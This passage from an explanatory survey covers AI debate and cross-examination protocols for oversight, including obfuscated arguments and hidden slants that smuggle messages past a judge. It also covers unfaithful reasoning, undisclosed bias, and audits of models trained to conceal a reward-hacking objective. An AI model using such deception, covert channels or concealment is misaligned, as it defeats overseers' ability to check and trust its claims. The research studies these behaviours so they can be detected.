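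Other shifts are harder to spot. *RankJudge* (2026), a system that generates test conversations for AI judges, deliberately includes a flaw in which "primary factor" becomes "one of several factors" a few turns later. Its instructions also require the model to change its wording, so a judge has to compare what the two statements mean.

### Why the question goes to an earlier copy

In the primes example, asking which meaning the respondent intends is enough. A longer argument has more ambiguities than the judge has time to resolve, and once the challenger attacks a step, the respondent can choose the meaning that protects it. Barnes and colleagues therefore have the challenger question a copy of the respondent saved just after it wrote the claim. Nothing in the copy's context shows which step the challenger will attack, so it can't tailor its answer. The questioning happens outside the main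 debate, so it takes none of the judge's time.

In the iceberg example, the challenger asks whether "displacement" covers the ice and the air or only the ice. If the copies consistently give the same meaning, the challenger attacks the step that fails under that meaning. If they disagree, the challenger quotes the disagreement. If a copy refuses to endorse a claim, the challenger can quote the refusal when the respondent later relies on that claim.

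Barnes and colleagues also link the rule to a theoretical result about how hard a problem debate can settle. Their practical evidence is weaker, because they say the rule helped in several examples but don't report how often verdicts were correct with and without it. They suspect that the game has no stable best strategy, because a debater must coordinate with some copies of itself while remaining unpredictable to another.

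A reader of their post compared a slippery respondent to a player in a word-guessing game who keeps changing the word to fit the answers so far. *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested models in a similar game. A model secretly chose one of ten numbers or objects and answered yes-or-no questions about it. After each answer, the researchers copied the conversation and, in the copy, asked the model what it had chosen.

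The target changed at least once in 94% to 100% of games, depending on the model and the task. An automatic check found no contradictions in GPT-4o's answers, although its target changed in every game. Questioning copies can therefore reveal a shift that the main conversation doesn't show. The results also suggest that a model's claim may have no settled meaning when it is made, even without any intent to deceive.

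### Imitating copies with teams of two

People can't be copied, so Barnes and colleagues proposed using a debater's partner to imitate a copy, though they had not tested this. Alice and Bob debate while their partners wait outside. If Alice suspects that Bob has changed his meaning to suit the debate, she issues a challenge. Bob's partner reads the debate, including Bob's private notes, only up to the claim in question. Bob and his partner then each answer Alice's question about the claim. Alice's partner reads the whole debate and both answers, and guesses which answer came from Bob's partner. If the guess is correct, Alice wins the debate. If Bob has kept to his original meaning, the two answers should be hard to tell apart.

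Readers soon found loopholes. A random guess succeeds half the time, so a debater who expects to lose should issue a challenge even if the opponent has done nothing wrong. The challenge also leaks information, because Alice's partner reads the whole debate while Bob's partner sees only part of it.

One reader suggested that Alice ask a yes-or-no question and win if Bob and his partner answer differently. But then Alice could ask a question so obscure that two honest partners would probably disagree. Bob and his partner could also agree to always answer yes. Two proposed fixes for this were to negate the question for one of them, or to word it so that a yes helps Alice.

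AI systems don't need partners, because a computer can restore an earlier state of the conversation. Vague questions are still a problem, though, because the rules let a challenger ask the same question about ten times and choose which answer to show the judge. If an honest respondent gives a stray answer to a vague question 10% of the time, ten attempts will produce at least one 65% of the time (1 − 0.9¹⁰). Showing the judge all ten answers would make it much harder to present an occasional slip as a change of position.

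### False premises held consistently

Cross-examination is better at catching a premise that shifts between answers than one that stays the same, because a respondent can avoid contradiction by sticking to one false premise and accepting everything that follows from it. Questioning may still expose such a premise, for example if the model says outright that the patients were equally ill, an assumption the original argument left out. But showing that the assumption is false takes evidence from outside the respondent's answers, such as medical records.

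Cohen and colleagues saw signs of this in their method's failures. In about 80% of the examined cases where the challenger accepted a false claim, the respondent had also answered at least one question wrongly. One model claimed that an octahedron has eight corners, when it has six. Under questioning, it repeated the number and added that three edges meet at each corner. Both answers are true of a cube. To expose the error, the challenger needed to ask about something the model might answer correctly, such as the number of faces. An octahedron has eight faces, but a solid with eight corners and three edges at each has six.

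The method did better on claims that a model had made up on request. Using the majority result of three examinations, ChatGPT rejected 87% to 99% of these claims, compared with 76% to 84% of its genuine mistakes. This is likely because a model asked to invent a falsehood often has the right answer available and gives it when questioned.

Larger models may not solve the problem. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) asked models each question 16 times and separated the errors that varied from those that stayed the same in every answer. Varying errors became much rarer in larger models, but consistent errors did not. A detector that looks for variation between answers scored 0.82 to 0.92 on varying errors, where 0.5 is chance, but only 0.36 to 0.54 on consistent ones. Cross-examination could do better because it asks different questions instead of repeating the same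 one.

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tested whether false beliefs trained into a model survive questioning. They trained Llama 3.3 70B on thousands of generated documents that treated a false claim as true, such as that cakes normally bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. A second model, Claude 4 Sonnet, then spent four turns pointing out contradictions and arguing against the claim. Most of the false beliefs survived, and the trained models often argued back with supporting details from the documents. When the researchers put the false claim in the model's instructions instead of training it in, the model often gave it up.

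The model's answers on related subjects, such as estimates of a bakery's maintenance costs, also changed to fit the false beliefs it was trained on, which makes contradictions harder to find. Beliefs that conflicted with basic knowledge, such as a false law of gravity, were more fragile, presumably because they contradicted many things the model still got right. An ordinary mistake may be easier to expose than these trained beliefs, because nobody has trained the model on thousands of documents that support it.

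Chang and Geng found the same limit with 51 of their problems about cause and effect. No form of questioning corrected any of the models on these problems, because the models reached the wrong conclusion through orderly reasoning that didn't contradict itself.

A challenger with different knowledge might supply the missing fact. Tan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions that Qwen2.5-14B consistently got wrong, although it might have been wrong in some other way on the rest.

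## How large an argument questioning can cover

The treatment argument has only a few steps, so a challenger can examine them all. A research report written by an AI agent may depend on thousands of steps, and one false step can invalidate the conclusion. Theoretical computer scientists have studied how long an argument can get before a challenger can no longer find that step. Their results are theorems about idealised debates, and most of them concern whether the judge reaches the right verdict, which can happen without anyone finding the false step.

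### Why the judge checks only one step

If a long calculation gives a wrong result, at least one step must be wrong. The respondent writes out the result of every step, the challenger points to one that doesn't follow from the results before it, and the judge checks only that step. If the calculation is correct, every challenge fails.

In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) work out how much the judge has to read. They model the calculation under debate as a network of simple operations, each of which combines two bits into one. In a network of about a million operations, the challenger needs 20 bits to name one of them, since 2²⁰ is about a million. The judge reads those 20 bits, the disputed result and its two inputs, a total of 23 bits. For a network a thousand times larger, the judge reads only about ten more bits.

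The judge can read so little because the challenger does all the searching, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues assume the challenger is all-powerful. They also assume everyone knows what each operation should do, but ordinary arguments have no agreed rules for their steps. If the challenger points to the step from "more patients survived" to "the treatment is better", the judge still has to see why the second claim doesn't follow from the first.

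### PSPACE and NEXP

Computer scientists sort problems into complexity classes by how the time or memory needed to solve them grows with problem size. They usually treat a problem as manageable if the time grows polynomially, for example with the square of the size. Exponential growth soon becomes impractical. If a problem of size n takes 2ⁿ steps, one of size 100 takes about 10³⁰ steps.

Irving and his co-authors proved in 2018 that debate between perfect players can settle every problem in PSPACE, with a judge who needs only polynomial time. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, even if it needs exponential time. A typical example is whether the first player can force a win in a board game with a limited number of moves. The answer is yes if the first player has an opening move, then a response to every possible reply, and so on until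 they win. Debate has the same structure, because the defender of a correct answer has a response to every objection. There are too many possible games to search, but two perfect players can show a judge who wins by playing one.

NEXP, a class thought to be much larger, contains problems whose "yes" answers have proofs that may be exponentially long. Suppose the respondent falsely claims that a map of 10³⁰ countries can be coloured with three colours so that no two neighbours match. The colouring would be too long to write out. If the challenger asks about two neighbouring countries in a plain debate, the respondent can name two different colours. In cross-examination, the challenger asks separate copies of the respondent about one country each. A copy that doesn't know the other question can give consistent answers only by following a colouring fixed in advance. Any such colouring gives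 at least one pair of neighbours the same colour, and a challenger with unlimited computing power can find that pair.

In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano write that these results led them to hope debaters could show that an enormous argument was sound by exploring only a small part of it. They came to think this "overly optimistic" because real debaters have limited computing power. They argue that a judge can essentially trust only conclusions that an honest debater with such limits has the resources to verify.

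### Doubly-efficient debate

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents debate protocols that keep the work manageable for both the honest debater and the judge. The honest debater needs little more time than it would take to solve the problem, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The judge needs far less, and the number of human judgements doesn't grow with the length of the argument.

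The main protocol works with probabilities because people disagree in their judgements. If every human judgement had a fixed answer, the challenger could point to a wrong step, as in the million-step calculation. One of the paper's examples is a review of whether caffeine helps college students learn. A researcher supplies the plan, which excludes any study with a clear methodological flaw.

1. The respondent carries out the plan and states a probability at each step. When it leaves out a study, for example, it might put the chance that a person would find a clear flaw in that study at 75%.
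2. A random draw based on the stated probability settles the step. Both debaters contribute to the draw, so neither can control it.
3. The challenger accepts the step or stops the debate.
4. If the challenger stops the debate, the judge puts only the disputed question to human raters. The respondent wins if the share who see a flaw is close enough to 75%, and otherwise the challenger wins.
5. If the challenger never stops the debate, the result of the last step is the answer.

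Under the theorem, the honest debater wins at least 60% of the time, and repeating the debate and taking the majority result makes this as reliable as needed. The theorem requires that small errors in the judgements don't build up into a large error in the conclusion. Formally, the probability of the final answer may change by at most K times the largest error in any single judgement. The number of human judgements is constant for a given K, but it grows with K² and can be very large. With K = 1, the published formula gives about 20 million samples of the disputed judgement. Proofs often use far larger constants than a practical system would need, but the theorem alone doesn't show that a few raters would be enough.

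The protocol can also miss a premise hidden in the plan. Suppose studies that found no benefit from caffeine mostly went unpublished. The respondent could follow every instruction correctly and still reach the wrong conclusion, because the plan depends on published studies being representative. The challenger would find no faulty step. In a second version of the protocol, the respondent also writes the plan and has to justify it step by step. One step is then the claim that reviewing published studies answers the question, and the challenger can expose the hidden premise by disputing that claim.

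Both versions require the respondent to write out the whole argument in a form people could check. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that an argument can be too long for an AI system to write out in this form, even when it is short in a form that another AI system could judge.

### Obfuscated arguments

Debaters can avoid writing out the whole argument by splitting a claim into parts and expanding only the disputed part. This worked for the primes below a million because the challenger could count the primes in each half and see which claimed count was wrong. In an obfuscated argument, both debaters know that the conclusion is false, but neither can tell which part is wrong.

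Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps, exactly one of which is false. Checking 20 steps at random gives a 2% chance of finding the false one, and a 50% chance requires checking 500.

A standard example uses a huge number that is the product of two large primes. A quick test can prove that the number is not prime without finding its factors, and no known method finds them in a reasonable time. A dishonest respondent claims that the number is prime, divides the possible factors into q ranges, and says that each range contains none. The challenger knows that at least one of these statements is false but would have to factor the number to say which.

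The challenger can still tell the judge that there must be a mistake somewhere, but a dishonest challenger can say the same about a sound argument. In both cases the judge sees a long argument that one debater calls reliable and the other says contains an error they can't point to. Barnes and Christiano think a judge could learn to distrust arguments like the one in the prime-number case, so they worry more about arguments that look ordinary.

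They make one by picking a related statement that is about 50% likely to be true if the answer is wrong, then arguing that it is true and that it implies the answer. If F is the false answer and A is the statement, the respondent now makes two claims, "A" and "if A, then F". Exactly one is false, but nobody knows which, because nobody knows whether A is true. The respondent can split each claim again in the same way. After ten rounds there are 1,024 claims, of which one is false.

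Barnes and Christiano report that they could build such arguments for all the physics questions they were studying. Honest arguments looked similar. Two had about 30 parts each when they were less than half written, and the judge often had to be at least 99% sure about a part to side with the honest debater. Barnes and Christiano give worked examples but don't count how often a fresh expert failed to find the flaw.

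They conclude that a judge can trust a long argument only if random checking would probably find a flaw. This can be true because the argument is short enough or because it is robust, meaning that it fails only if many of its steps are false. Suppose a 1,000-step argument fails only if at least a quarter of its steps are false. If it does fail, 20 random checks will find a false step more than 99% of the time (1 − 0.75²⁰ ≈ 0.997), compared with 2% for an argument that fails because of a single false step.

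### Prover-estimator debate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes a debate in which the respondent splits its claim into several parts. The challenger estimates how likely each part is to be true, and doesn't have to find the flaw. The respondent then chooses a part and says whether the estimate is too high or too low. The debate continues on that part until the claim is simple enough for a person to judge. The respondent gains points for being right about the direction of an error, in proportion to the error's size, and loses points for being wrong.

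Suppose a claim has ten parts, one of which is false, and neither side knows which. The challenger gives each part a 90% chance of being true. The respondent picks one part and says that 90% is too low. It gains 0.1 points if the part is true, which happens nine times in ten, and loses 0.9 if the part is false. On average it gains nothing (0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0), so it no longer benefits from hiding the flaw.

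A dishonest challenger might try to defeat a sound argument by giving every claim a low probability. The protocol therefore compares the challenger's estimate for each claim with its estimates for the parts of that claim, and finally with a human judgement. A challenger that doubts a true claim must eventually contradict either itself or the human judge. The rewards grow each round, so an honest respondent gains more when that contradiction occurs than it lost in earlier rounds.

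The theorem has one half for each side. An honest respondent can count on a minimum reward if it meets two conditions:

- It can answer every question that the breakdown raises.
- The breakdown is stable. If each part has at most a small chance ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a chance ρε of changing, where ρ is a modest number.

An earlier version of the paper defined stability incorrectly, which made the main theorem wrong. Three researchers who later joined as authors found and fixed the error.

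The other half of the theorem limits what a dishonest respondent can gain, even with an unstable argument. For every respondent, there is a challenger that keeps the respondent's reward low while using only somewhat more computing power. How much more depends heavily on q, because the bound on the challenger's size grows with 2³ᵠ, which is 512 for three parts and about a billion for ten. The proof shows that such a challenger exists, but the procedure for constructing it needs the true answers, so developers can't run it and would have to hope that training finds one. The guarantee also holds only on average over many questions, so the respondent can still succeed with a false answer to some of them.

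This protection also causes the protocol to reject some correct arguments. Buhl and colleagues think instability makes the protocol less useful but not less safe, because an unstable argument leads to no answer rather than a false one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could prove mathematical claims in a language a computer can check, and use this protocol for claims that rest on many pieces of evidence.

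This kind of debate can prevent a wrong verdict without exposing the flaw in the argument. In the ten-part example, the respondent gets no reward for the false claim, but nobody learns which part was false, so a reader still doesn't know what the argument wrongly assumed.

### Arguments that need every premise

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) replaces the estimates with random checks. The respondent splits its claim into parts and says which are true. The challenger can win at once by showing that the conclusion is too sensitive to errors in the parts. Otherwise it picks a part at random, giving more weight to those that matter most, and the debate continues on that part. The challenger needs to understand how the argument fits together, but it doesn't need to know which part is false.

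Their measure of sensitivity is equivalent to ρ in the stability condition. Suppose a claim is true if most of 99 published papers support it, and the respondent says that 66 do. If the claim is false, at least 17 of those 66 papers don't support it, so checking one of the 66 at random finds an error about a quarter of the time, and the sensitivity is about 4. If the respondent says that only 50 papers support the claim, one error would overturn the majority, and the sensitivity is 50. If an argument needs all of its 99 premises, the sensitivity is 99.

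According to the theorem, a false claim loses a debate with probability at least 1/ρᵈ, where d is the number of times the debate splits the disputed part. The table applies this to three rounds of splitting.

| How the claim depends on its 99 parts | Sensitivity | Chance of catching a false claim in one debate | Debates for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needs a majority, and 66 support it | About 4 | 1 in 64 | About 190 |
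| Needs a majority, and 50 support it | 50 | 1 in 125,000 | About 370,000 |
| Needs all 99 | 99 | 1 in 970,299 | About 2.9 million |

Unlike the prover-estimator result, this guarantee holds for each question separately, and honesty is the best strategy whatever the opponent does. An honest respondent always wins if it can solve every part and its breakdown isn't too sensitive. Li, Xun and colleagues also prove that no protocol that learns about human judgement only by asking people questions can need substantially fewer human judgements. Any substantial reduction would require some other knowledge of how those judgements work.

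If a conclusion rests on a single stated premise, the challenger can always question that premise. Length becomes a problem when a conclusion needs many premises at once, because one false premise is easy to hide among the true ones.

A judge may not need a challenger when an argument is robust. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) develops protocols in which the judge questions a single respondent, and Li, Xun and colleagues note that one of these protocols relies on a condition closely related to low sensitivity.

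The protocol relies on a rule for combining the parts, which everyone agrees on in advance and which must give the right conclusion whenever the answers about the parts are right. Publication bias, for example, breaks the rule that a claim is true if most published papers support it. The respondent could describe all 99 papers correctly and still be wrong, and no amount of random checking would reveal why. The theorem excludes this case by assuming that people can recognise a valid breakdown. But an unstated premise can make an invalid breakdown look valid, so someone has to find the premise before the guarantee applies.

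### Slants too small to challenge

A respondent can also give a one-sided picture without saying anything the challenger could successfully dispute. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) gives the example of a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe. The respondent can prove the bridge is unsafe by choosing evidence that also suggests poor maintenance caused the damage. The judge then reaches the correct verdict but also forms an impression about the cause, which nobody debated.

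Holland and colleagues study this in the doubly-efficient protocol, where the respondent states a probability at each step. Their respondent shifts every probability slightly up or down, depending on a hidden message. They prove that shifts below a certain size barely affect who wins. They also prove that the information the shifts convey about the message grows with the number of steps and the square of the shift, until they reveal the whole message. This second theorem assumes that the steps are uncertain, with true probabilities between 1% and 99%, and that the judge doesn't already know the message.

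This particular channel looks narrow. With K = 1, the first theorem covers shifts of at most about 0.04 percentage points. At that size, the second theorem guarantees that a large part of the message gets through only after on the order of six million steps. Choosing which true facts to mention, as in the bridge example, could convey far more in a single paragraph, but the theorems don't measure that.

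As a partial remedy, Holland and colleagues let the challenger object to the average error over a window of recent steps. A slant too small to prove at any one step becomes detectable if it stays in the same direction. Under their rules, an honest respondent still wins at least 60% of the time, while one with a large enough constant slant wins less than 1% of the time. With a window of 1,024 steps, the challenger can catch constant slants half as large as the largest the first theorem allows. But the judge has to check more steps, and a slant that kept changing direction could cancel out in the average.

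For exposing bias, this means that a challenger should look for patterns across many answers as well as for individual mistakes.

### Learning what the judge will accept

The protocols above assume that the debaters already know, or can accurately predict, how people will judge each question. In training, the debaters have to learn this from the verdicts. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) studies how many wrong answers the respondent proposes while it learns. The debaters know a set of possible judging standards but not which one the judge uses, and they never see the correct answers.

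Lechner and colleagues define a number, the debate learning dimension, that measures how hard a set of standards is to learn. They prove that, for debaters who cooperate and don't randomise, this number equals the smallest limit on mistakes that the debaters can guarantee. If it is infinite, the debaters can't guarantee any limit.

In one constructed example, opposed debaters propose wrong answers in up to half of all rounds, while cooperating debaters make at most one mistake. The respondent can't tell which argument will convince the judge on a new question, so it can lose even when its answer is true. The example proves that opposition can hurt learning, but not that it commonly does.

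Another theorem shows that, for some sets of standards, a perfect judge would allow at most d mistakes, but k wrong verdicts cause a number of mistakes proportional to k × d. If d is 10, five wrong verdicts could cause dozens of mistakes. In ordinary learning from labelled examples, the rate of mistakes can eventually fall to about the rate of wrong labels, but here it may never fall that far. A judge who overlooks a hidden premise in a few training debates could therefore cause more mistakes than the number of debates misjudged.

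### Vague and evaluative premises

These theorems concern well-defined claims. At the lowest level, each question must have a correct yes-or-no answer or a fixed probability that a person would say yes. Many real assumptions are vaguer than that or express a value.

If the premise is that the new treatment's side effects are tolerable, the respondent in the doubly-efficient protocol might say that 60% of raters would agree. If the challenger stops the debate and about 60% do agree, the respondent wins. This tests a prediction about the raters, but doesn't settle whether the side effects are tolerable or whether patients should be the ones to decide. Buhl and colleagues, who use debate to argue that an AI system is safe, limit their argument to research questions that don't involve value judgements.

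Questioning can sometimes make a vague premise precise. "The two groups of patients were alike" is hard to judge, but a challenger can ask whether their average age differed by more than two years. Someone still has to decide which differences matter and how large a difference is acceptable, and the theorems treat those decisions as already made.

Some knowledge also doesn't come from step-by-step reasoning. A doctor who has seen thousands of patients may be right to feel that those on the new treatment looked healthier from the start, but be unable to prove it to a layperson. Barnes and Christiano think experts are justified in being 90% confident far more often than they can write an argument that would justify that confidence to a layperson. Debate can check a written argument but has no good way to check a judgement based on experience.

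## Biases that never appear in the argument

A model can give a faultless explanation for a conclusion that something else produced. In the loan case from *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Claude Sonnet 4 described the applicant's debts as too large for their income when it refused the loan, and as a weakness that good credit outweighed when it approved it. The debts and the income were the same both times. Both explanations are defensible because a borderline application contains real reasons for approval and for refusal, so a model can find accurate reasons for either decision, whatever caused it. Researchers call an explanation unfaithful if it leaves out something that influenced the answer.

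### Planting a cue

To show that an explanation is unfaithful, researchers need to know what influenced the answer. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues supplied the influence themselves by adding an irrelevant cue to the prompt, such as an answer that an authority supposedly favoured. The models' answers shifted towards the cue, but their explanations didn't mention it.

Developers have since trained models to reason at length before answering, and a cue might show up in that reasoning. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested this on 12 reasoning models with downloadable weights.

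1. The model answers a multiple-choice question without a cue.
2. It answers the same question with a cue that points to a wrong option chosen at random.
3. If the answer changes to that option, Young counts the cue as having influenced the model.
4. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, reads the reasoning and decides whether it acknowledges relying on the cue.

Across 498 questions and five written cues, the models' answers changed in this way 10,276 times. Their reasoning acknowledged the cue in 69.7% of these cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. It also varied with the cue, but had almost nothing to do with the size of the model.

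| What the cue claimed | Acknowledged |
|---|---|
| The model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% |
| Data tags attached to the question list this answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone got this answer from the answer key without authorisation | 79.4% |

The models disclosed cues that looked like cheating most often and social pressure least often. This is a problem for cross-examination because deference to experts and to one's own earlier answers is much more common in ordinary arguments than use of a stolen answer key.

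The percentages depend heavily on the method. In a 2025 study using the same types of cue, Yanda Chen and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet disclosed the cues 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Young got 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1, and suggests that more explicit cues and a looser standard for acknowledgement explain part of the difference. Classifying the same responses a second way raised Young's overall figure from 69.7% to 82.6%. In all of these measurements, the models failed to acknowledge the cue in a substantial share of the answers it influenced.

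Which text the challenger can read also matters. A rough keyword count found signs of the cue in about 87.5% of the reasoning but only 28.6% of the final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%. A challenger that sees only the final answer therefore misses many of these signs, and showing it the reasoning would be an easy improvement. Young didn't ask the models follow-up questions, so the experiment doesn't show how many would have named the cue if questioned.

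Even a model's full written reasoning may be incomplete. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) made models answer arithmetic problems immediately, but placed meaningless filler, such as the numbers from 1 to 100, before the answer. The filler raised Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy on one task from 45.8% to 57.0%, so the model was doing useful computation that didn't appear in the text. In another test, it had to multiply two numbers but write "N/A" if the product was odd. It followed this rule in 33.5% of the relevant cases without filler and 44.5% with it, and the visible text never showed the check. These tasks are artificial, and ordinary written reasoning helps far more than filler does, but the results show that something can affect an answer without appearing in the transcript.

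### One résumé, two names

Suppose a model screens applicants for a software job. Greg's résumé lists eight years of experience but no work with cloud systems, which the job involves, so the model rejects him. When the same résumé carries the name Lakisha, the model recommends an interview on the grounds that eight years of experience outweigh the lack of a skill she could soon learn. The names come from a study by the economists Bertrand and Mullainathan, who sent employers identical résumés under different names. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) applies a similar technique to models.

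A challenger that sees only Greg's rejection might ask these questions.

| Question | Likely answer | Why it doesn't reveal the bias |
|---|---|---|
| Does Greg really lack cloud experience? | Yes | The stated fact is accurate |
| Does the job require it? | Yes, the advertisement mentions it | The stated reason is relevant |
| Would you reject anyone without it? | No, other strengths could make up for it | The standard is loose enough to fit either decision |
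| Did his name affect your decision? | No | The judge has no way to check |
| Would you have interviewed him under another name? | No, the same reasons would apply | Nobody has tested the prediction |

The third question could work if the model committed to a strict rule, because the challenger could then look for an applicant who got an interview despite the rule. But hiring decisions rarely follow strict rules, and a sensible respondent will leave room for exceptions.

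The last question becomes useful once the challenger tests the answer. The challenger changes "Greg" to "Lakisha" in the résumé, leaves every other word the same, and gives it to a fresh copy of the model, which recommends an interview. The prediction was wrong, even though each stated reason is as plausible as before.

One pair isn't enough to establish a bias, because a model's answers vary between runs and the decision on a borderline résumé might flip by chance. Suppose the challenger runs 1,000 résumés under both names, with these made-up results.

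| | Greg gets an interview | Greg doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| **Lakisha gets an interview** | 300 | 60 |
| **Lakisha doesn't** | 20 | 620 |

The 920 résumés with the same outcome under both names give no sign of bias in either direction. If the name made no difference, the other 80 should split roughly 40–40. The chance of a split as uneven as 60–20 is less than 1 in 50,000. Changing the name from Greg to Lakisha raises the interview rate by four percentage points, from 32% to 36%.

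*Biases in the Blind Spot* uses this comparison to define an "unverbalized bias". A feature qualifies if it meets two conditions:

- Decisions flip in one direction more often than in the other, by more than chance would explain.
- The model cites the feature as a reason in no more than 30% of the cases where the decision flipped.

On 1,336 résumés, most of the biases that met this definition were about three to five points. Five of the seven models favoured women in this way, and five favoured applicants whose names or affiliations suggested they were Black.

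The comparison shows that the name matters overall, but not which applicants' results the name changed. In the made-up example, if chance flips are equally common in both directions, they account for about 20 of the 60 résumés that succeeded only under Lakisha's name. The name accounts for the other 40, and the explanations don't show which résumés belong to which group.

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) checked whether reading the model's reasoning would have been enough to detect the bias. They took 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the applicant's apparent race or gender. Neither factor was acknowledged in the reasoning for any of them.

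That is well below the disclosure rates for planted cues. One likely reason is that a planted cue is a strange sentence about the correct answer, while a name is an ordinary part of a résumé. Karvonen and Marks also suggest that a model doesn't need to reason step by step to screen a résumé, so it can easily supply reasons afterwards. Planted-cue experiments may therefore overstate how often models disclose the biases they already have.

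Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned one race-related feature in 67.5% of its ordinary responses, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1. Such mentions did not necessarily acknowledge that the feature influenced the decision. In the loan decisions, for example, Grok mentioned applicants' backgrounds but called them irrelevant.

### Choosing what to change

A counterfactual test can only find the effect of a feature that someone thinks to change. *Biases in the Blind Spot* automates the search for features to test. One model reads 30 sample inputs and proposes features that might matter, and the system then creates versions of each input with and without the feature. The system found a preference for Spanish speakers in one model's hiring decisions, although the job description didn't mention languages. To check the method, the researchers instructed a model to apply 40 biases without mentioning them in its reasoning.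 The system found 34 of them.

The change must also leave everything else the same. A quality check removed 42% of the proposed features because the edited versions might have differed in some other way. Changing only one feature may be impossible, since a name or a college can suggest social class as well as race.

A model can also pass a bias test in one setting and fail it in another. In a simple test with instructions not to discriminate, Karvonen and Marks found racial gaps of no more than about two points in four open models. They then kept the instructions but added a company's name, its location and a description of its culture. The gap for Mistral Small 24B grew from 2 to 11 points in favour of Black applicants.

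An employer may not be able to avoid the problem by telling the model to ignore names. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) tried this with Japanese résumés, and a bias in favour of women persisted in all five models. Deleting the names may not be enough either. When Karvonen and Marks used anonymous résumés, models still favoured applicants with links to historically Black colleges.

Cross-examination could include counterfactual tests. Barnes and colleagues already let the challenger question a copy of the respondent, and a further rule could let the challenger edit the input before running the copy. The judge could then compare the decisions on the original and edited inputs without having to choose between two plausible explanations. None of these hiring studies tried this in a debate.

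### Two copies argue before a third

Debate can also be used to measure bias. Rennard, Xypolopoulos and Vazirgiannis (2025), in *Bias in the Mirror*, asked models to rate their agreement with statements about politics, religion, sexuality and other subjects on a scale from −10 to 10. Two copies of the same model then argued opposite sides over four turns. A third copy, assigned to neither side, rated the statement before and after reading the debate. In a second version, the copy defending the model's original opinion was told to argue badly.

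The researchers treat a smaller shift as a sign of a stronger bias. The table gives the average shift in points for some of the models, and the shift from merely rewording the statement.

| Model and language | Rewording | Fair debate | Lopsided debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, English | 1.09 | 2.49 | 3.39 |
| GPT-4, Arabic | 1.16 | 1.50 | 2.33 |
| GPT-4, Chinese | 1.50 | 1.69 | 3.91 |
| Mistral Large, English | 0.50 | 1.85 | 4.79 |
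| Mistral Large, Arabic | 0.61 | 2.45 | 2.08 |
| Mistral Large, Chinese | 0.09 | 0.39 | 0.29 |
| Qwen2 72B, English | 0.41 | 0.28 | 0.05 |
| Qwen2 72B, Chinese | 0.40 | 0.99 | 1.08 |
| Jais 13B, English | 0.09 | 5.56 | 4.78 |
| Jais 13B, Arabic | 2.19 | 4.66 | 3.80 |
| Smaller Llama 3.1, English | 0.34 | 8.82 | 8.91 |

Qwen2 hardly moved in English, while the smaller Llama model moved almost nine points. After lopsided debates, Mistral Large moved nearly five points in English but only 0.29 in Chinese. GPT-4 also took more conservative positions on social questions in Chinese than in English.

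These shifts are hard to interpret as amounts of bias. The Llama model moved about equally far whether or not one side argued badly, which suggests that almost any debate sways it, not that it has little bias. A firm opinion may also rest on good reasons. In a similar test, none of the twenty human participants moved by even one point on abortion rights, but this alone doesn't mean that anything irrelevant was influencing them.

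The method measures how firmly a model holds a position but can't show where the position came from. Rennard and colleagues attribute the language differences to the cultural content of the training data, but didn't test this explanation. Two copies of the screening model could argue at length about whether Greg deserves an interview without either mentioning his name, and the third copy might share their bias.

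### Models trained to keep a secret

A challenger faces a different problem when a model has learned to conceal something. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in how its training scored answers, and to hide that it was doing so. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective, and three found it.

Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes giving the same task to an AI investigator, which succeeded in 13% of attempts, or 42% when a further process combined the findings of many investigators. Success depended on both tools that searched the model's training data and tools that examined its internal activity. In one investigation, the investigator suspected from the internal activity that the model recommended bottled water too often, then confirmed this by talking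 to the model.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) extended this approach to 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B. Each had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and had been further trained not to confess it. An AI investigator could make ten guesses about the behaviour and succeeded if any was right.

The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs using ordinary conversation alone. It did well on behaviours that appear in everyday replies, such as flattery. Success rose to 58.0% with the most effective addition, in which a second model wrote the openings of many texts and the target continued them outside the usual chat format, where it was less guarded.

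Tools that examine or alter a model's internals gave mixed results. They helped with some of the easier targets, raising average success from 40.2% to 46.9%, but made the investigator slightly worse at auditing models trained more strongly against confessing. A tool meant to push a model's internal activity towards honesty reduced overall success from 35.5% to 22.3%. The altered models often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the investigator wasted time pursuing these false leads, so confessions need checking as much as denials do.

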